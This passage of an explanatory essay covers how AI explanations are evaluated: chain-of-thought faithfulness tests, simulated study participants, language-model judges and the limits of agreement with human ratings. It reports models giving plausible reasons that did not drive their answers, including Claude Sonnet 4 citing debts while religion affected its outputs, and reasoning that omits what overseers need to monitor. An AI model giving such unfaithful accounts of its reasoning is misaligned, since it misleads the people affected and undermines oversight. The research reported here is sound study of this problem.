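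*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews the later work. One comparison found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but it used only hints about the user's beliefs and one set of exam questions. Other researchers found signs that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. That is encouraging for auditors who can read the internal reasoning, but not for Bob, who gets only the letter. A third group separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because reasoning can seem faithful and still omit a factor that the model's overseer needs to know about.

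Planted hints are artificial, and a model might leave one out of its explanation because it seems irrelevant to the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether Bob is a greater risk than his neighbour and when asked whether the neighbour is a greater risk than Bob. If it gives a sensible argument each time, citing debts in one answer and income in the other, the arguments probably didn't determine the answers. Reasoning models did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

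Another approach is to alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, and models could still reach the correct answer after some of these changes. This may mean that the written steps played no part in producing the answer, but a model that can do a sum in one step will also get it right without the working, even if the working was accurate.

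None of these tests examines the model's internal workings. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Inconsistency is good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, and Arcuschin and colleagues used it alone to show that Claude Sonnet 4's references to debts hid the effect of religion. Consistency is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the researcher may not have varied the factor that mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a framework for checking how reliable the tests are.

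### Why fluent text hides the gap

Viewers can sometimes spot a bad heatmap. If the highlighting for "husky" falls on the snow, they can see that something is wrong with the model or the heatmap. Written reasons from a language model rarely look wrong in this way. The model learned to write from human text, so when it explains a rejected loan, it gives the kind of reason a loan officer would, whether or not that reason affected the output. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about systems trained on explanations written by people, where the training makes the text plausible but does nothing to make it faithful.

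A written explanation also suggests more than a heatmap does. "We rejected you because your debts are 45% of your income" states a cause. Bob can check the 45% against his own records and find it correct, which makes the whole sentence more believable. But he has confirmed only the figure, and his debts may not be the reason he was rejected.

### Simulated participants

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a program to do the task that participants would do in a user study. To compare two explanation methods for its loan officers, the bank would assemble a few thousand applications, attach an explanation from the first method to each, and train the program to predict the loan model's decision. It would then test the program on new applications, repeat the process with the second method, and compare the two accuracies.

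The team tried this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting faults in a model's training data. When one explanation gave the program significantly higher accuracy than another, people showed a similar gap. Chen and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people. They warn against treating the program's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy, since the program has no cognitive biases.

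A poor result is more informative than a good one. If a program can't find the answer in thousands of explanations, a loan officer who sees 20 probably won't either, unless she has knowledge that the program lacks. A good result shows only that the information is there, possibly in a form that people can't use, such as a decision encoded in the tenth decimal place of a number.

When the task is to predict the loan model's outputs, Hullman and colleagues' proof implies that an ideal program with enough examples could learn the model from the applications alone, so no explanation would improve its score. Any difference in score between two explanation methods must therefore come from the program's limitations, which may not resemble a loan officer's.

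### Language models as judges

Asking a language model to rate explanations takes even less time. The five industry researchers interviewed for *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) said that automated judges are almost always their default for evaluating open-ended text, because collecting human ratings takes too long.

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared 14 language-model judges with 216 people. They used a system that recommends films by following links in a database. For example, it can get from *Interstellar*, which the viewer has watched, to *Dark Water* through the category "drama film". A language model wrote explanations of the recommendations with different amounts of information. The people and the judges rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as whether the explanation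 was satisfying or increased transparency.

| What the writing model received | People's average | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| No viewing history or link, but instructions to write for a lay person and aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Viewing history and both instructions | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Viewing history and the lay-person instruction | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
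| The actual link behind the recommendation | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Only the explanations in the last row came from what the recommender had actually done, and both people and judges rated them lowest. People liked those in the first row most, although the writing model had no information about the viewer and invented their tastes or viewing history. The raters could not notice this because they were judging recommendations made for someone else and couldn't see the link.

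Both groups may have preferred the invented explanations because they were longer. The true explanations were the shortest, at about one sentence each, and both groups generally gave higher ratings to texts that were longer or harder to read. A fairer test would compare true and invented explanations of the same length. Still, a company that chose its explanations by either group's ratings would have dropped the true ones.

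A judge can also go wrong when it checks narrower points. Hossain and colleagues built a tool for inspecting three automatic scores of explanations that a model had written for its answers to questions about images. In one case, the model had to name the relationship between a cow and a sheep. It wrongly answered "symbiotic" instead of "competitive", and its explanation discussed both. One score, the share of relevant objects in the image that the explanation mentions, was a perfect 1.00, because the text mentioned a cow and a sheep. Another measures how far the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. A second model rated the support for "symbiotic" at 0.915 and for "competitive" at 0.995, and the other options got almost nothing:

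0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) ≈ 0.48

That score does reveal a muddled explanation. In another case, a bad explanation of a shirt's colour scored close to zero on the same measure, but partly because the procedure had blanked out the colour words before scoring, which left little to judge.

Sixteen practitioners, mostly doctoral students, used the tool and a plain spreadsheet for ten minutes each. They flagged an average of 2.4 suspicious explanations or scores with the tool and 1.7 with the spreadsheet. Nobody checked whether the flagged cases were real errors, and the study didn't measure how often the scores match people's judgments. The study shows that practitioners find reasons to doubt a score when they can see how it was produced.

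### What agreement with human ratings would prove

Researchers usually validate a judge by checking whether it agrees with people, but people often disagree with each other. Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 among people who rated the same kind of explanation. The judge closest to the human ratings, a version of xAI's Grok, reached 0.45.

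A judge can agree with the average rating better than raters agree with each other, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. The reliability of the average can be estimated with the formula for Cronbach's alpha, treating raters as questionnaire items. Each film explanation had about 17 raters. If Krippendorff's alpha is a rough guide to the correlation between two raters, a value of 0.08 gives the average a reliability of (17 × 0.08) / (1 + 16 × 0.08) ≈ 0.60. Even a perfect judge of what people in general think would then correlate with that average at only about √0.60 ≈ 0.77. Noise in the ratings therefore explains some of the weak correlations between automatic scores and ratings, and researchers should report this ceiling beside their results.

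If a judge did reach the ceiling, the bank could use it instead of a survey to predict which letter applicants would prefer. The bank still wouldn't know whether the letters were true, because a judge that reproduces people's ratings also reproduces their preference for long and invented explanations. Like the applicants, the judge has access to the letter but not the loan model. Agreement with people's ratings also wouldn't show that the letters help anyone, since these ratings have been a poor guide to how well people predict a model or make decisions with it.

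Disagreement with ratings is also easy to misread. If a researcher counts the changes in a counterfactual because she thinks people like short ones, a correlation near zero refutes her assumption. If she uses a removal test to measure faithfulness, the same correlation doesn't count against the test, because people may find the explanations that expose a model's faults hardest to believe. She should check the test on models whose workings she already knows. A score meant to reflect understanding has to predict how well people anticipate the model's outputs, and one meant to reflect usefulness has to predict their decisions.

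Wardatzky and colleagues recommend a limited role for language-model judges. Developers could use a large model to narrow many candidate explanations down to a few, test those on people, and check separately whether the explanations are factually accurate. Using the model first may eliminate short, true explanations before anyone checks the facts.
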